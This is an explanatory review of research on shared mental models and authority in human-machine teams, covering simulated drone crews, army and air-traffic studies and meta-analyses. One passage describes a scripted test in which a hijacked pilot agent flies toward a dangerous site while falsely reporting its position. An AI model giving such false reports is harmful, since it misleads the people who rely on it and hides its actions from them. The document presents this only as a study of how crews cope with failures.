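# Shared mental models, shared intent and the division of authority in human-machine teams

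## What do teammates share, and what does it mean to have authority?

A human-machine team is a group of people and machines that pursue a common goal through tasks that depend on each other. Examples include a fighter pilot flying beside an uncrewed wingman and a programmer who gives part of a job to a software agent, a program that chooses some of its own actions in pursuit of a goal. Psychologists, engineers and computer scientists have studied such teams for decades, often in aviation, and two problems recur in their work. Team members must share enough knowledge to coordinate their actions. They must also settle who may decide what, and sometimes change that division of authority during the work.

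*The Evolution of Human-Autonomy Teams in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems Operations* (Demir, McNeese and Cooke, 2019) describes a simulated drone crew of three who communicate only by typed messages. The navigator plans the route and sends it to the pilot, who flies the aircraft. In one version of the task, the pilot is a computer program. The photographer sets the camera and photographs targets on the ground. A mission lasts 40 minutes and usually has 11 to 13 targets, all inside restricted zones that the aircraft may enter and leave only at set points. The crew must exchange messages in the same order for every target. The navigator tells the pilot what is coming, then the pilot and photographer agree on a height and speed that suit the camera, and finally the photographer tells the other two whether the picture was good.

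Each member has a role, which is the set of tasks and duties the others expect of that member. The roles are interdependent. The pilot must fly low enough for the photographer to get a usable picture, but cannot work out the right height without the photographer.

### Knowledge that lasts

A mental model is organised knowledge that a person uses to explain and predict how something works. It is stored in long-term memory and is much simpler than the thing it represents. In their review of the field, *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams*, Andrews and colleagues (2022) stress that a person can "run" a mental model to get a prediction, which a list of facts does not allow. The photographer runs one when judging whether a pass at a given speed will blur the picture. A model can be wrong and still useful. The review repeats the psychologist Donald Norman's example of people who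 press a calculator's clear key many more times than they need to because they misunderstand how the machine works, but still succeed in clearing it.

In 1993 Cannon-Bowers, Salas and Converse, three psychologists who studied team training, applied the idea of mental models to teams. If the members' models fit together, each member can predict what the others will do and need, and can act before anyone asks. They proposed that a shared mental model can include up to four kinds of model. The equipment model covers how the technical systems work, which for the drone crew means the aircraft and the camera. The task model covers what the crew has to get done, the procedures for doing it, and what might go wrong. The team model covers what the teammates are like, including their skills and habits, such as a photographer who tends to ask for a second pass or a pilot program that handles long messages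 badly. The interaction model covers roles and the pattern of communication, including the order in which the drone crew's messages pass.

Later researchers mostly combine the four kinds of mental model into two, taskwork (the job and its tools) and teamwork (the members and how they deal with each other). Mathieu and colleagues (2000), in *The influence of shared mental models on team process and performance*, measured the two separately in 56 pairs of students on a flight simulator and found that both were associated with better performance.

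"Shared" can mean held in common, like a belief, or divided up, like a dessert. Cooke, Salas and colleagues (2000), in *Measuring Team Knowledge*, point out that teams share knowledge in both ways. A nurse in an operating theatre has some knowledge in common with the surgeon, but does not need everything the surgeon knows and could hardly acquire it. Their knowledge does have to be compatible, so that each has accurate expectations of the other. Stout, Cannon-Bowers and Salas (1996), in *The Role of Shared Mental Models in Developing Team Situational Awareness*, give a similar example from a two-seat fighter. The pilot does not need to understand the radar in detail, because that is the other officer's job, but must recognise when crucial flight information is missing from the radar scope in order to supply it.

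More overlap is not always better, either. If everyone had to know everything, there would be little point in having a team. *Shared mental models and task decomposition* (2022) argues that when members can split a task into parts, needless overlap may overload them with information and make the team perform worse.

Researchers disagree about whether shared knowledge also has to be true. Some define sharing purely as agreement, so that two models are shared to the extent that they yield the same answers to the same questions. Others also require accuracy, since a whole crew can agree and be wrong. Andrews and colleagues sensibly suggest that the requirement depends on the kind of knowledge. Agreement is enough for a convention, such as which side to pass on in a corridor. Knowledge of an aircraft's flight characteristics must also be accurate, because agreeing on the wrong stall speed doesn't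 help the crew.

No member of a team holds all the knowledge, so members rely on each other to remember different facts, and they know whom to ask for which. Psychologists call this transactive memory. The drone's pilot can leave the camera settings entirely to the photographer, as long as the pilot (or the pilot's program) has a record that the photographer is the one to ask about them.

### The picture of the moment

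To know where the aircraft is now, teammates need situation awareness as well as a mental model. The engineer Mica Endsley divided situation awareness into three levels: perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means and projecting what comes next. The photographer reads the height on the screen, realises that it is too great for the lens, and predicts that the aircraft will still be too high when it reaches the target. Each level depends on the one before. Failures are common and can be deadly. Stout and colleagues cite an analysis of 175 military aircraft mishaps that investigators had attributed to human error, which found that most came from problems with situation awareness.

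Two easily confused terms extend the idea to a group. *Situation Awareness in Human-AI Teams* (2022), a chapter in a report by the National Academies, the US scientific advisory body, gives Endsley's definitions of both. Team situation awareness is the degree to which every member has the awareness their job requires. It fails if the pilot and navigator know the altitude limit for the next target but the photographer, who is planning a shot around it, does not. Shared situation awareness is the degree to which members have the same awareness of the things that several of them need to know. In the drone crew, those are the next target, the altitude and the speed, but not the shutter setting, which only the photographer uses.

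Perfect team awareness would guarantee shared awareness, because two people who are both right about the altitude must agree about it. But a crew can have shared awareness without perfect team awareness, because its members may agree on every common item while one of them misses something that only that member needs. They may also agree on a false altitude, which is worse for everyone than disagreeing about it.

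Some researchers define team awareness by how members interact rather than by what they have in their heads. Saner (2009) presents a rival to Endsley's definition, in which team situation awareness consists of "coordinated perceptions and coordinated actions". Cooke, Demir and McNeese (2016), in *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players*, go further and treat the interaction itself as the team's thinking, because a crew whose knowledge is perfectly distributed will still fail if nobody passes it on in time. The drone researchers therefore measure awareness by putting an unexpected obstacle in the crew's way and scoring a one if the crew overcomes it and a zero if not. This test catches failures that a questionnaire would miss, but it also mixes awareness with skill and luck, since a crew might see the obstacle clearly and handle it badly. As definitions, the two views are closer than they sound,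 since one describes what members need to know and the other describes how that knowledge reaches them.

A team's lasting model and its picture of the moment, which Cooke and colleagues call the team mental model and the team situation model, inform each other. With a good mental model, a member knows where to look, can infer what the instruments leave out, and understands cues that would puzzle a newcomer. When events contradict the model's predictions, members have grounds to revise it. Stout and colleagues add that teams build and refine their shared models mainly when there is time to talk, and then draw on them when there is none. A drone crew that has discussed during a quiet stretch what to do about a missed target can later act on that discussion with one short message or none.

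Machines complicate this division. In a crew with fixed roles, who does what is part of the lasting model, and members learn it once. If tasks can move between a person and a machine during the work, members must also track who is doing what from minute to minute, as the National Academies' committee notes. For example, a pilot may understand the autopilot very well and still not know whether it is switched on.

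### Common ground and shared intent

Common ground is what the parties know, and know that they all know, at a given point in their work. Suppose the navigator and the photographer both see a new altitude limit on their screens. Until one of them acknowledges it, the navigator cannot count on the photographer to plan around it, and has to send a message to check that the photographer has seen it. The term comes from the study of conversation. Some writers use it as another name for shared situation awareness, but this leaves out the requirement that the parties know they share the knowledge. The National Academies committee fairly objects that common ground is hard to measure.

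Shared intent is commitment to a common goal, with enough common understanding of its purpose to adapt when the plan fails. Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021) argue in *Human–Autonomy Teaming* that members must not only have the same goal but also intend to support it and let each other know that they do. Theories of joint intention define this requirement formally.

### How a machine can have a model

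These terms were all developed to describe people, but we can apply them to the pilot program without settling whether it understands anything. For the purposes of teamwork, a machine has a model of something if it keeps a representation of that thing and the representation changes what the machine does. Andrews and colleagues emphasize the second condition. For them, a system's expectations about its surroundings or its teammates count as a model if they can lead to useful action in advance.

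The drone crew's pilot program shows what such representations look like. Its builders at the US Air Force Research Laboratory used ACT-R, a framework for simulating human thought in software, and gave the program a lasting set of about 2,400 if-then rules and a vocabulary of 58,000 words. One module stores the program's intentions for completing the task, and another stores its representation of the problem at hand. A separate situation component holds something like a picture of the moment. It supplies context to the parts that read messages, write them and handle the flying, and those parts update it as they act.

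Having a model of a teammate takes more than storing information about them. Suppose the program stores the height the photographer wants for the next target and starts to descend before the photographer asks. It then has a model of the photographer, in the operational sense. If it stored the same number but never used it, the number would not help the team. Cooke and colleagues apply the same standard to people. They assume very little about the form knowledge takes in the head, and infer that knowledge from what people do. The committee's talk of machine "self-awareness" should also be read operationally. It means that a system tracks its own performance and limits, and implies nothing about consciousness.

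Machines built for a single job generally have a task model but no team model, because they make no inferences about the people who use them. Where designers have fixed a machine's behaviour, there is one correct set of expectations about it, and the human teammate has to learn it. The earlier dispute over agreement and accuracy then mostly goes away, because the person's model has to be accurate. When the machine can also adapt, each teammate needs a model of the other. *A pilot-wellness-informed ecological framework for human-autonomy teaming in future fighter aviation* lists what a pilot must understand about the machine, including its mode, its limits and what it is about to do. It also says the machine needs a usable model of the pilot's intent, attention and workload.

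### Authority, responsibility, ability and control

Authority is the right to decide or act on a matter, regardless of who or what carries out the action. Responsibility is the duty to answer for the result. Ability is the capacity to perform the action, and control belongs to whoever or whatever is directing it at that moment. Usually one party has all four, and the distinctions are unnecessary.

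In December 1972, the crew of Eastern Airlines Flight 401 became preoccupied with a faulty indicator light for the landing gear and did not notice that the autopilot had disengaged. The aircraft descended into the Florida Everglades. The crew had the authority to decide how the aircraft flew, the responsibility for flying it safely and, as airline pilots, the ability to do so. But they did not have control while they worked on the light, and they wrongly believed that the autopilot did. A rule giving people the final say would not have helped, because the crew already had it.

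Designers sometimes separate authority from control on purpose. In *Joint ISR Collab with Autonomous Pilots* (Agbeyibor, 2024), people worked with an automated pilot on a simulated surveillance mission. Participants disliked a mode in which the machine could reject their input, and complained that it didn't explain its decisions. Their clear favourite was a mode in which the machine avoided enemy weapons by itself while they kept, as they saw it, full authority over navigation. In this mode, the machine had some of the control near an enemy ship, but the person still had the right to decide where the aircraft should go.

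Machines can have different degrees of authority, which Lyons and colleagues use to distinguish automation from autonomy. An automated system may have the authority to trigger a preset response when a reading crosses a threshold, but its designer or operator has decided beforehand when and where it runs. An autonomous system has some authority to direct its own actions. Responsibility is harder to transfer to a machine than authority. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models* (2022) reports that researchers generally agree a human should be in charge of the team, partly because people are legally and morally accountable for their actions.

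The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman thinks that this is a reason to drop the word "teammate". He argues that it leads users to expect a colleague and then leaves them disappointed, whereas a name like "supertool" makes it clear who is in control. The committee keeps the word because it draws attention to the coordination that such machines need, but rejects the idea that team members must be equal in authority or responsibility. The drone crew supports that last point. Its pilot controls the aircraft throughout the mission, while the navigator decides where it goes next and sets the limits on its speed and height.

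## Do human teams with shared mental models perform better?

Teams whose members have similar and accurate mental models tend to perform better, though the difference is moderate. This pattern has held as the number of studies has doubled. The reason is less clear, because good teamwork can also produce shared models, and most studies only record whether the two occur together.

### Comparing what people know

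Researchers cannot observe a mental model directly, so they reconstruct it from a person's judgements. They usually start with a list of concepts from the team's work. Each member, working alone, rates how closely each pair of concepts is related. A program then turns each member's ratings into a network, in which lines join the concepts that the member sees as closely related.

Lim and Klein (2006), in *Team mental models and team performance*, used this method with soldiers in the Singapore Army. They wrote 14 statements about the soldiers' tasks and equipment, including one about maintaining weapons in the field and another about understanding the enemy's weapons. The soldiers rated each of the 91 possible pairs of statements on a scale from one to seven. They then did the same for 14 statements about teamwork, such as whether members trust each other.

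Pathfinder, the program that Lim and Klein used, treats the ratings as distances between concepts and removes the direct line between two concepts if a route through others is shorter. Suppose that one soldier's ratings put concept A at a distance of 1 from B, B at 3 from C, and A at 5 from C. The route from A to C through B is only 4 long, so Pathfinder deletes the direct line. To compare two people, it divides the number of lines that appear in both networks by the number of distinct lines that appear in either. The score ranges from 0, when the networks have no lines in common, to 1, when they are identical.

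Imagine that the drone crew's pilot and navigator rate four concepts: height, speed, zoom and picture quality. Four concepts allow six possible links. An expert in aerial photography rates them too, and the three networks come out like this:

| Possible link | Pilot | Navigator | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Height and speed | yes | yes | no |
| 2. Height and zoom | yes | yes | no |
| 3. Speed and zoom | yes | yes | no |
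| 4. Height and picture quality | yes | no | yes |
| 5. Speed and picture quality | no | yes | yes |
| 6. Zoom and picture quality | no | no | yes |

The pilot and navigator share three of the five links that at least one of them drew, so their overlap is 3/5, or 0.6. The expert draws only three links, connecting the picture to each of the three settings. The pilot connects the picture only to height, and the navigator connects it only to speed. Each of them therefore shares one of six links with the expert, an overlap of 1/6, or about 0.17, so both are mostly wrong even though they agree fairly well with each other.

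Researchers call the overlap between teammates' mental models "similarity" and the overlap with an expert's model "accuracy". Members who all match the expert closely must also match each other, but teammates can match each other without matching the expert. In Lim and Klein's teams, the average overlap between members was only 0.20 for both tasks and teamwork. The three army captains who supplied the expert answers overlapped more, by 0.71 on tasks and 0.59 on teamwork, but still did not fully agree. "Accurate" here therefore means close to the experts' average.

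A questionnaire is much quicker. Some questionnaires simply ask members whether they agree, with items such as "We understand each other". The answers show what members believe about their agreement, and a crew whose networks have nothing in common could sincerely give itself full marks. Other questionnaires ask each member to rate the concepts one at a time, for importance say, and leave the researcher to calculate whether the ratings match. That does test agreement, but it shows nothing about how each person connects the concepts. (Researchers who think that a team's cognition lies in its interaction would study the messages instead.)

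### Student pilots and infantry teams

In *The influence of shared mental models on team process and performance*, students flew simulated combat missions in pairs, and each student completed the ratings alone. Pairs with more similar models went on to show better team processes, which are the things members do together, such as coordinating and communicating. Pairs with better processes performed better. Once the researchers controlled for team processes, similarity had no further relationship with performance, a result called full mediation. This fits the theory well, because if a shared model helps at all, it should help by changing what the two students do.

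Lim and Klein's study is valuable because it examined working teams rather than pairs of students who met for an experiment. It covered 71 combat teams of seven or eight soldiers each. The army had assigned the soldiers to teams at random and given every team the same training programme. Lim and Klein measured the soldiers' mental models ten weeks after the teams formed. Three weeks later, each team spent a day in the jungle carrying out six tasks, such as laying an ambush and evacuating casualties, while trained assessors rated how quickly and how well it worked.

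Both similarity and accuracy predicted the performance ratings. For models of the task, the correlation with performance was 0.29 for similarity and 0.42 for accuracy, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no linear relationship. For models of teamwork, the figures were 0.21 and 0.23. When Lim and Klein put both task measures into one analysis, each still predicted performance, so accuracy is not just another measure of similarity. The teamwork result is less certain, because similarity fell just short of statistical significance once accuracy was included.

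Lim and Klein found no sign that agreement helped more when the team was right. They had also expected this effect, which seems reasonable because a team that agrees on a bad plan will carry it out efficiently. They point out that such combined effects are hard to detect, and 71 teams is a small sample for detecting them. Earlier studies had disagreed about accuracy too. In 2000, Marks and colleagues found that teams with more accurate models performed better, while Webber and colleagues found no significant relationship. In a 2005 laboratory study, Mathieu and colleagues found no benefit from accuracy alone, but teams did best when their models of teamwork were both similar and good.

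### The pooled evidence

Because these results are inconsistent, the best guide is a meta-analysis, which combines many studies statistically. *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Effective Teamwork* (DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus, 2010) combined 65 studies of team cognition, which includes transactive memory as well as shared mental models. Mesmer-Magnus, Niler and colleagues repeated the analysis with 128 studies and 4,943 teams in a 2017 paper also titled *The cognitive underpinnings of effective teamwork*. In 2017, team cognition correlated at 0.38 with team process and 0.35 with performance, slightly lower than the 0.43 and 0.38 found in 2010. These figures are corrected for random error in the measures, and the uncorrected 2017 figures are 0.32 and 0.30.

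With a correlation of 0.35, about 61 of every 100 teams in the better half for shared knowledge would also be in the better half for performance, assuming that both qualities follow a bell curve. If shared knowledge had nothing to do with performance, about 50 would be. The difference is useful, but 39 of the 100 teams would still perform below the midpoint. Differences in team cognition account for about 12% of the variation in performance (0.35 squared). The relationship also varies between settings, and Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues estimate that most true correlations with performance lie between 0.16 and 0.55.

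Shared mental models on their own, counting both similarity and accuracy, had a correlation of 0.32 with team process and 0.39 with performance. Transactive memory had a correlation of 0.44 with process and 0.29 with performance. Knowing whom to ask therefore seems more closely related to smooth teamwork, and a common understanding to better results. But in the 2010 analysis, transactive memory had the higher correlation with performance as well. Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues suggest that teams have since become more specialised and dispersed, and so rely more on a common understanding. That may be right, but the ranking changed when the sample doubled, so it could change again with more data.

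Shared knowledge might only be a sign of a close-knit team that is good at everything. To check this, Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues first predicted performance from team process and cohesion (how attached members feel to the team), which together accounted for 12% of the variation. Adding team cognition raised the figure to 17%. Cognition therefore still predicted performance with process held constant, which is hard to reconcile with the student-pilot study, where team process explained the whole effect. The check is rough because the correlations come from several different meta-analyses, one of them from 1995.

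*Conditioning team cognition* (Niler, Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues, 2021) examines which teams benefit most. Across 107 studies, the correlation with performance was again 0.35, but it ranged from 0.22 to 0.42 across kinds of team. It was highest in teams whose members differed in characteristics such as gender and age, and almost as high in teams that depended heavily on outsiders. It was also higher in teams that spread authority among their members (0.35) than in teams where particular people made the decisions. Niler and colleagues reason that clear lines of authority can partly substitute for shared knowledge, because everyone knows who will settle a disagreement. This is plausible, though the correlation for teams that spread authority was no higher than the overall average.

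### Why the method of measurement matters

*Measuring Shared Team Mental Models* (DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus, 2010), a separate analysis of 23 studies, compared ways of measuring the similarity of team members' mental models. All of them predicted performance, with correlations of 0.31 for Pathfinder networks and 0.32 for methods that ignored the structure of knowledge. Not all of them predicted team process. The correlation with process was 0.31 for Pathfinder networks, 0.17 for methods in which members sort concepts or arrange them on a map, and effectively zero (−0.05) for questionnaires and rating scales.

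DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus think that rating scales fail here because they don't capture how people organise what they know. Suppose the pilot and photographer in the drone crew both rate speed as very important. On a rating scale, this counts as agreement. But the photographer connects speed with blurred pictures, and the pilot connects it with getting out of the restricted zone quickly. As they approach the target, the photographer expects the aircraft to slow down, while the pilot is about to speed up. Only a measure of how their knowledge is structured would reveal this mismatch, which could disrupt their coordination.

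This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is limited. The Pathfinder figure for process comes from three studies with a total of 116 teams, and the questionnaire results varied enormously between studies. In their larger 2010 analysis, which sorted the studies differently and counted accuracy as well as similarity, DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus found that measures without structure also predicted process, though less strongly than structured ones (a correlation of 0.21 against 0.32). It is therefore safer to conclude that measures of structure are better predictors of process than that they are the only ones.

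Different methods of measuring shared mental models may not measure the same thing. In *Mental Model Metrics and Team Adaptability*, Resick, Murase and colleagues had 56 teams of four students run a simulated city in SimCity, with each student in charge of one area, such as finance or public works. Partway through, an earthquake forced the teams to switch from growing the city to restoring power, clearing land and building hospitals. The students judged the same ten decisions in three ways, by rating how closely each pair was related, by ranking them in order of priority and by scoring the importance of each. Teammates whose judgments looked similar by one method often didn't look similar by another. The correlation between similarity in the rankings and similarity in the importance scores was 0.02.

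Only the networks predicted how well the teams performed. Teams with more accurate networks adapted faster after the earthquake and ended with more inhabitants. Similarity did not significantly predict either outcome once the analysis included accuracy. Accuracy sped up adaptation mainly in teams whose members disagreed, the opposite of what Lim and Klein had expected. One possible reason is that a single well-informed member can steer the others in such a team, but Resick and colleagues did not test this.

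### Control towers

The most awkward results for the idea that shared mental models help come from air traffic control, where people have to anticipate each other all day. Smith-Jentsch, Mathieu and Kraiger (2005), in *Investigating linear and interactive effects of shared mental models*, collected mental models from 306 controllers and compared them with the safety and efficiency records of 47 airports. They measured agreement on how the positions in a tower depend on each other to meet their goals, and on which strategy suits which cue. Neither kind of agreement had a significant direct relationship with safety or efficiency.

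The two kinds of agreement did interact, however. The relationship between one kind and a tower's record depended on how much of the other kind its controllers had. Smith-Jentsch and colleagues had predicted an interaction, which makes the result harder to dismiss as chance. If they had measured only one kind of model, they would have concluded that shared models made no difference in control towers.

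Another study, by Mathieu and colleagues, covered 422 controllers in 43 Navy teams. Teams whose members had similar models of the task were more effective. Similar models of the team had no direct relationship with effectiveness, but the combination of the two was related to it. The control-tower studies' results differ on whether agreement on one subject is enough to predict better performance, but both suggest that researchers should look at several subjects together.

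The disappointing result at the 47 airports may be partly due to the kind of outcome measured. In the 2010 meta-analysis, team cognition correlated with performance at 0.44 when assessors judged performance and at 0.31 when researchers measured it objectively. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus had expected a gap, because assessors may give credit for looking coordinated and objective results depend partly on things outside the team's control, as a tower's safety record surely does. The same caution applies to Lim and Klein's study of soldiers, in which all the scores came from assessors.

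Shared models may also help in a way that a direct comparison of teams with and without them would understate. In *Shared mental models as moderators of team process-performance relationships*, teams planned a simulated construction project, and good team processes improved performance more when members had similar models of teamwork. In the student-pilot study, shared models appeared to produce the good teamwork itself. Shared models could do both, but the two accounts lead to different predictions about a team that has similar models and coordinates badly.

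### Which causes which?

Nearly all these figures describe observed differences among teams, which don't show what would happen if someone changed a team's models. Teams that communicate well will probably come to see their work similarly. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus accept this, and describe shared knowledge and team process as influencing each other. Success could have a similar effect, particularly on questionnaires, since members of a winning team have good reason to report that they understand each other.

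The order of measurement reduces this problem in some studies and worsens it in others. Lim and Klein measured the soldiers' models three weeks before the assessment, so the results cannot have shaped the models. Resick and colleagues measured theirs after two of the three rounds that followed the earthquake. By then, a team that had promptly rebuilt its power plants had also had a chance to learn how much they mattered, so its accurate network may have partly resulted from adapting well.

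Measuring the models first doesn't rule out a common cause. A good team leader could give soldiers a clear picture of their tasks and also drill them until they were fast. Time together could have both effects too. *Do familiar teammates request and accept more backup?* (Smith-Jentsch, Kraiger and colleagues, 2009) found that air traffic controllers who knew each other well asked for and accepted more help, and that their shared knowledge of each other appeared to partly explain why. But people who have worked together for years also have practised routines, and perhaps more trust, and it's hard to separate the effects of these from the effects of shared knowledge. Lim and Klein's design deals with part of this problem, because their soldiers had joined at random and had served together for the same ten weeks.

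The 2010 meta-analysis hints that such influences matter. Transactive memory correlated with team process at 0.78 in non-experimental studies and 0.49 in experiments. If shared knowledge were the whole explanation, the figures should be closer, though experimental teams also tend to be small and short-lived, which could account for some of the gap. A more direct test is to give randomly chosen teams training that builds shared models and see whether they outperform teams that spent the same time on something else.

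## Do shared mental models help teams of people and machines?

Nobody has yet shown directly that shared mental models help teams of people and machines. Studies of human teams compare what teammates know, but researchers have hardly ever done this when one teammate is a machine. Most researchers instead measure how mixed teams perform and communicate, then infer what the members knew or didn't know. Their results give fairly good reason to think that people need an accurate model of the machine. The evidence that the machine needs a model of the person is weaker, because so few machines have had one.

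### What changes when a teammate is a machine

Two people who work together form models of each other without anyone arranging it. A person can also learn through use what a machine does well and where it fails, and so form a model of it, but most machines have no model of the person.

In *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams*, Andrews and colleagues describe several ways a program can build the missing model of its human teammates. It can estimate how busy people are from their heart rate, or from how well they keep up a simple second task such as pressing a button at intervals. It can also observe someone at work and calculate which goal would best explain their choices, a technique called inverse reinforcement learning.

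Shared mental models are also harder to measure in mixed teams. In 2022 Andrews and colleagues judged that a machine could not easily fill in a rating scale or sit for an interview. A current language model can do both, but its answers may not match what guides its behaviour. When Andrews and colleagues wrote, no study had measured the knowledge of both the human and machine members of a team, or quantitatively linked any version of the shared-model idea to better performance in mixed teams.

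The closest studies have not fully tested whether shared mental models help teams of people and machines. Gervits and colleagues (2020) found that a common model helped a group of robots, but they did not check whether the human teammate's model matched it. Hanna and Richards (2018) found that shared understanding was associated with trust and performance in teams of people and virtual characters, but they measured it by asking participants how well they and the character understood each other. Even so, *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a review of 133 empirical studies, found that research concentrated on a few subjects, including shared mental models.

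### Three experiments with a drone crew

The most sustained work on mixed teams studies the simulated drone crew of navigator, pilot and photographer. Researchers ran three experiments, changing who or what flew the aircraft.

The researchers first tested the effect of merely believing that a teammate was a machine. Twenty crews flew five missions each, and every pilot was an ordinary participant in a separate room. In half the crews, the researchers told the navigator and photographer that the pilot was a computer. According to *The Evolution of Human-Autonomy Teams in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems Operations*, these crews planned less and handled targets less efficiently than the other crews. The efficiency score starts at 1,000 and drops by one point for every second the aircraft spends around a target, and by 200 for a bad or missed photograph.

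The effect was narrow. In their report on the same experiment, Cooke and colleagues give almost identical overall mission scores for the two groups, about 259 for crews who knew the pilot was human and 256 for crews who had been told it was a computer. The second group made more suggestions to each other, 696 against 511, though the difference did not reach the usual threshold for statistical significance. Cooke and colleagues interpret the extra suggestions as a wish to control the automation. These crews also liked their pilot more. They may not have believed the pilot was a computer, since 90% of them said afterwards that they had at some point suspected a human, but that figure is probably too high because the question was leading.

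This experiment did measure shared models, by comparing the members' concept networks after the first and last missions. The networks were no less similar or accurate in crews who thought their pilot was a computer. So the belief seems to have changed how crews worked without changing how much they agreed about the task. But the ratings covered only the task. A belief about the pilot would more likely affect the members' models of each other, and the researchers had no usable measure of those.

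For the next experiment, they used the real pilot program. Ten crews flew with it, ten with a novice human pilot, and ten with a trained experimenter who followed a script for asking teammates for the right information at the right time. The averages were:

| Measure | Program | Novice | Trained pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team's mission score | 293 | 249 | 398 |
| Pilot's own score | 608 | 765 | 854 |
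| Efficiency at targets | 820 | 866 | 939 |
| Observers' rating of teamwork (1 to 5) | 2.25 | 2.26 | 3.17 |
| Status updates sent | 14.9 | 19.3 | 25.5 |

On the overall mission score, the difference between the program's crews and the novices' crews was small enough to be chance. The program's crews were reliably less efficient at the targets, where the three members have to coordinate most closely. They also got worse between the first mission and the last, while the trained pilot's crews improved. (In four missions the program stopped responding altogether, and the researchers replaced those scores with statistical estimates.)

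The program did poorly with people even though it could fly well. In 120 test runs with simple software partners, it had averaged 889, better than the trained human did in the experiment. With people it averaged 608. Part of the problem was that the program could not follow loosely worded messages and sometimes malfunctioned when it received them, so the researchers had to give participants a template. Language models have since greatly reduced that problem.

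The other part has more to do with teamwork. Cooke and colleagues report that the program's crews asked for information more than they volunteered it, though the all-human crews did more of both. In the novice pilots' crews, questions about what others were doing fell from about 14 in the first mission to 7 in the last, as members learned to pass things on before anyone had to ask. In the program's crews, the number stayed between 5 and 6 throughout. The program had a record of what it needed but could not work out in time what its teammates needed. A teammate with no model of the others would behave this way, but the link to mental models remains an inference, because the researchers collected knowledge ratings in this experiment and left the results out of their report.

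The last experiment tested how crews cope when things break. Twenty pairs of participants flew ten missions, in two sessions a week or two apart, with a trained experimenter imitating the program's limited language. This is a Wizard-of-Oz experiment, in which a hidden person plays the part of the machine. Three kinds of trouble came up:

- Display failures removed or corrupted information on the pilot's or photographer's screen.
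- Agent failures made the pilot misunderstand a message or fail to anticipate what the crew needed.
- A cyber-attack near the end of the final mission made the pilot fly to a site known to be dangerous while claiming to be somewhere else.

Performance improved over the ten missions, and crews volunteered more information and asked for less. Over time they overcame more of the display failures but fewer of the agent failures, and they dealt badly with the cyber-attack. Perhaps they learned how the displays failed but not how the pilot failed. The experiment can't confirm this because it did not measure what participants expected of the pilot. It also had no comparison group, so the general improvement may be only the effect of practice.

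### Is team cognition in the knowledge or in the messages?

Cooke and her colleagues cite these experiments, and earlier ones with all-human crews, as support for their theory of interactive team cognition. The theory holds that a team's interaction is its thinking, and that communication and coordination are more directly tied to results than anything the members know individually.

One of their measures uses the times of the drone crew's three fixed exchanges about each target: the navigator's information (*I*), the negotiation over height and speed (*N*) and the photographer's feedback (*F*). The coordination score is

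κ = (*F* − *I*) / (*F* − *N*)

If the navigator's information arrives three minutes before the feedback and the negotiation takes place one minute before it, κ is 3. If the information instead arrives 30 seconds before the feedback, after the negotiation, κ is 0.5. How κ changes from target to target indicates how stable the crew's coordination is, regardless of what its members know. In the belief experiment, this stability did not differ reliably between the two groups.

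The researchers also measure how regular a crew's communication is. For each minute of a mission, they note which members sent a message. They then find the moments when the same combination of senders recurs, and calculate what share of those recurrences belong to longer repeated sequences. A score of 0% means the sequence never repeats, and 100% means it repeats perfectly. Demir and colleagues conclude that crews with the program were too rigid, crews with a novice pilot were too erratic, and crews with the trained pilot did best because they fell in between.

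The percentages they print to illustrate this are for single example crews, not averages. The program's crew scored 52%, the novice's 34% and the trained pilot's 47%. The belief experiment's figures, 78% for a crew that thought its pilot was a computer and 46% for one that did not, also describe one crew each. Demir and colleagues do say that crews of the first kind were more regular as a group, but when Cooke and colleagues tested all 20 crews in their earlier report, they found no significant difference.

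The best evidence for the theory comes from the crews with a trained pilot, who asked the right question at the right moment. These crews performed much better than the others, even though their navigators and photographers were just as inexperienced. However, the trained pilot also knew the task better than a novice did, so we can't tell from the experiment whether better communication or better knowledge was responsible.

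Researchers who favour shared models can reply that good communication depends on knowledge. A pilot who sends the new altitude before the photographer asks must know that the photographer needs it. So Andrews and colleagues treat shared models as the structures that make team cognition possible. The cyber-attack also supports their view. When a teammate sends false messages, more messages from that teammate make things worse, and someone has to know independently where the aircraft should be.

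Much of this dispute is about what to call "cognition", but the two sides make different predictions. Researchers could test these by measuring how well each crew's mental models match, then cutting off its messages halfway through a mission. If matching knowledge lets members anticipate each other, performance should fall less in well-matched crews than in others. If performance depends on the communication itself, the drop should be about the same in both. Researchers could also give every crew the same training and vary only the timing of one scripted teammate's messages. The drone experiments did neither. The student-pilot study and the pooled studies of human teams tried to separate the effects of shared knowledge and communication statistically, but they reached different conclusions.

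### An expert disguised as a machine

An experiment in virtual reality comes close to the silent test, though it had a different purpose. In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task Affects Team Performance* (Qin, Lee and Sajda, 2025), teams of three steered a spacecraft through a series of rings. One member controlled left and right, another up and down, and a third the speed, and each had a different view out of the craft. Ten teams had three people new to the task. In 12 others, two newcomers flew with "Alice", whom the researchers introduced as an advanced AI. Alice was an experimenter who knew the task well and spoke through a voice changer.

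The teams with Alice did worse than the human teams, despite including an expert. They did about as well on the largest rings but fell behind on the smaller ones. Alice pressed the controls about as often as a human in the same role, but her two human teammates pressed theirs far more than their counterparts in the human teams. They also spoke less often and more briefly.

Less talking can't be the whole explanation, because the human teams still had a clear lead in some trials where the researchers banned speech. Neither kind of team did significantly better when its members could talk freely than when they could not talk at all. A supporter of interactive team cognition could fairly answer that the members were still interacting through the movements of the craft, but would then need to explain the extra button presses.

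Trust doesn't explain the result either. After the first session, participants rated Alice as less helpful than a human in the same role, but by the third the difference had disappeared. Their trust in Alice also rose with each session. Yet the gap in performance was not significant in the first session and was clear in the second and third.

Qin and colleagues suggest that the AI's inability to form a shared mental model with its teammates may be to blame. They did not measure any mental models, and the suggestion seems inconsistent with their design, because the "AI" was a person who could form a model of her teammates as well as anyone. If models were the problem, the participants more likely had the wrong model of Alice. They might have expected her to miss things and corrected for errors she wasn't making, which would fit the extra button presses.

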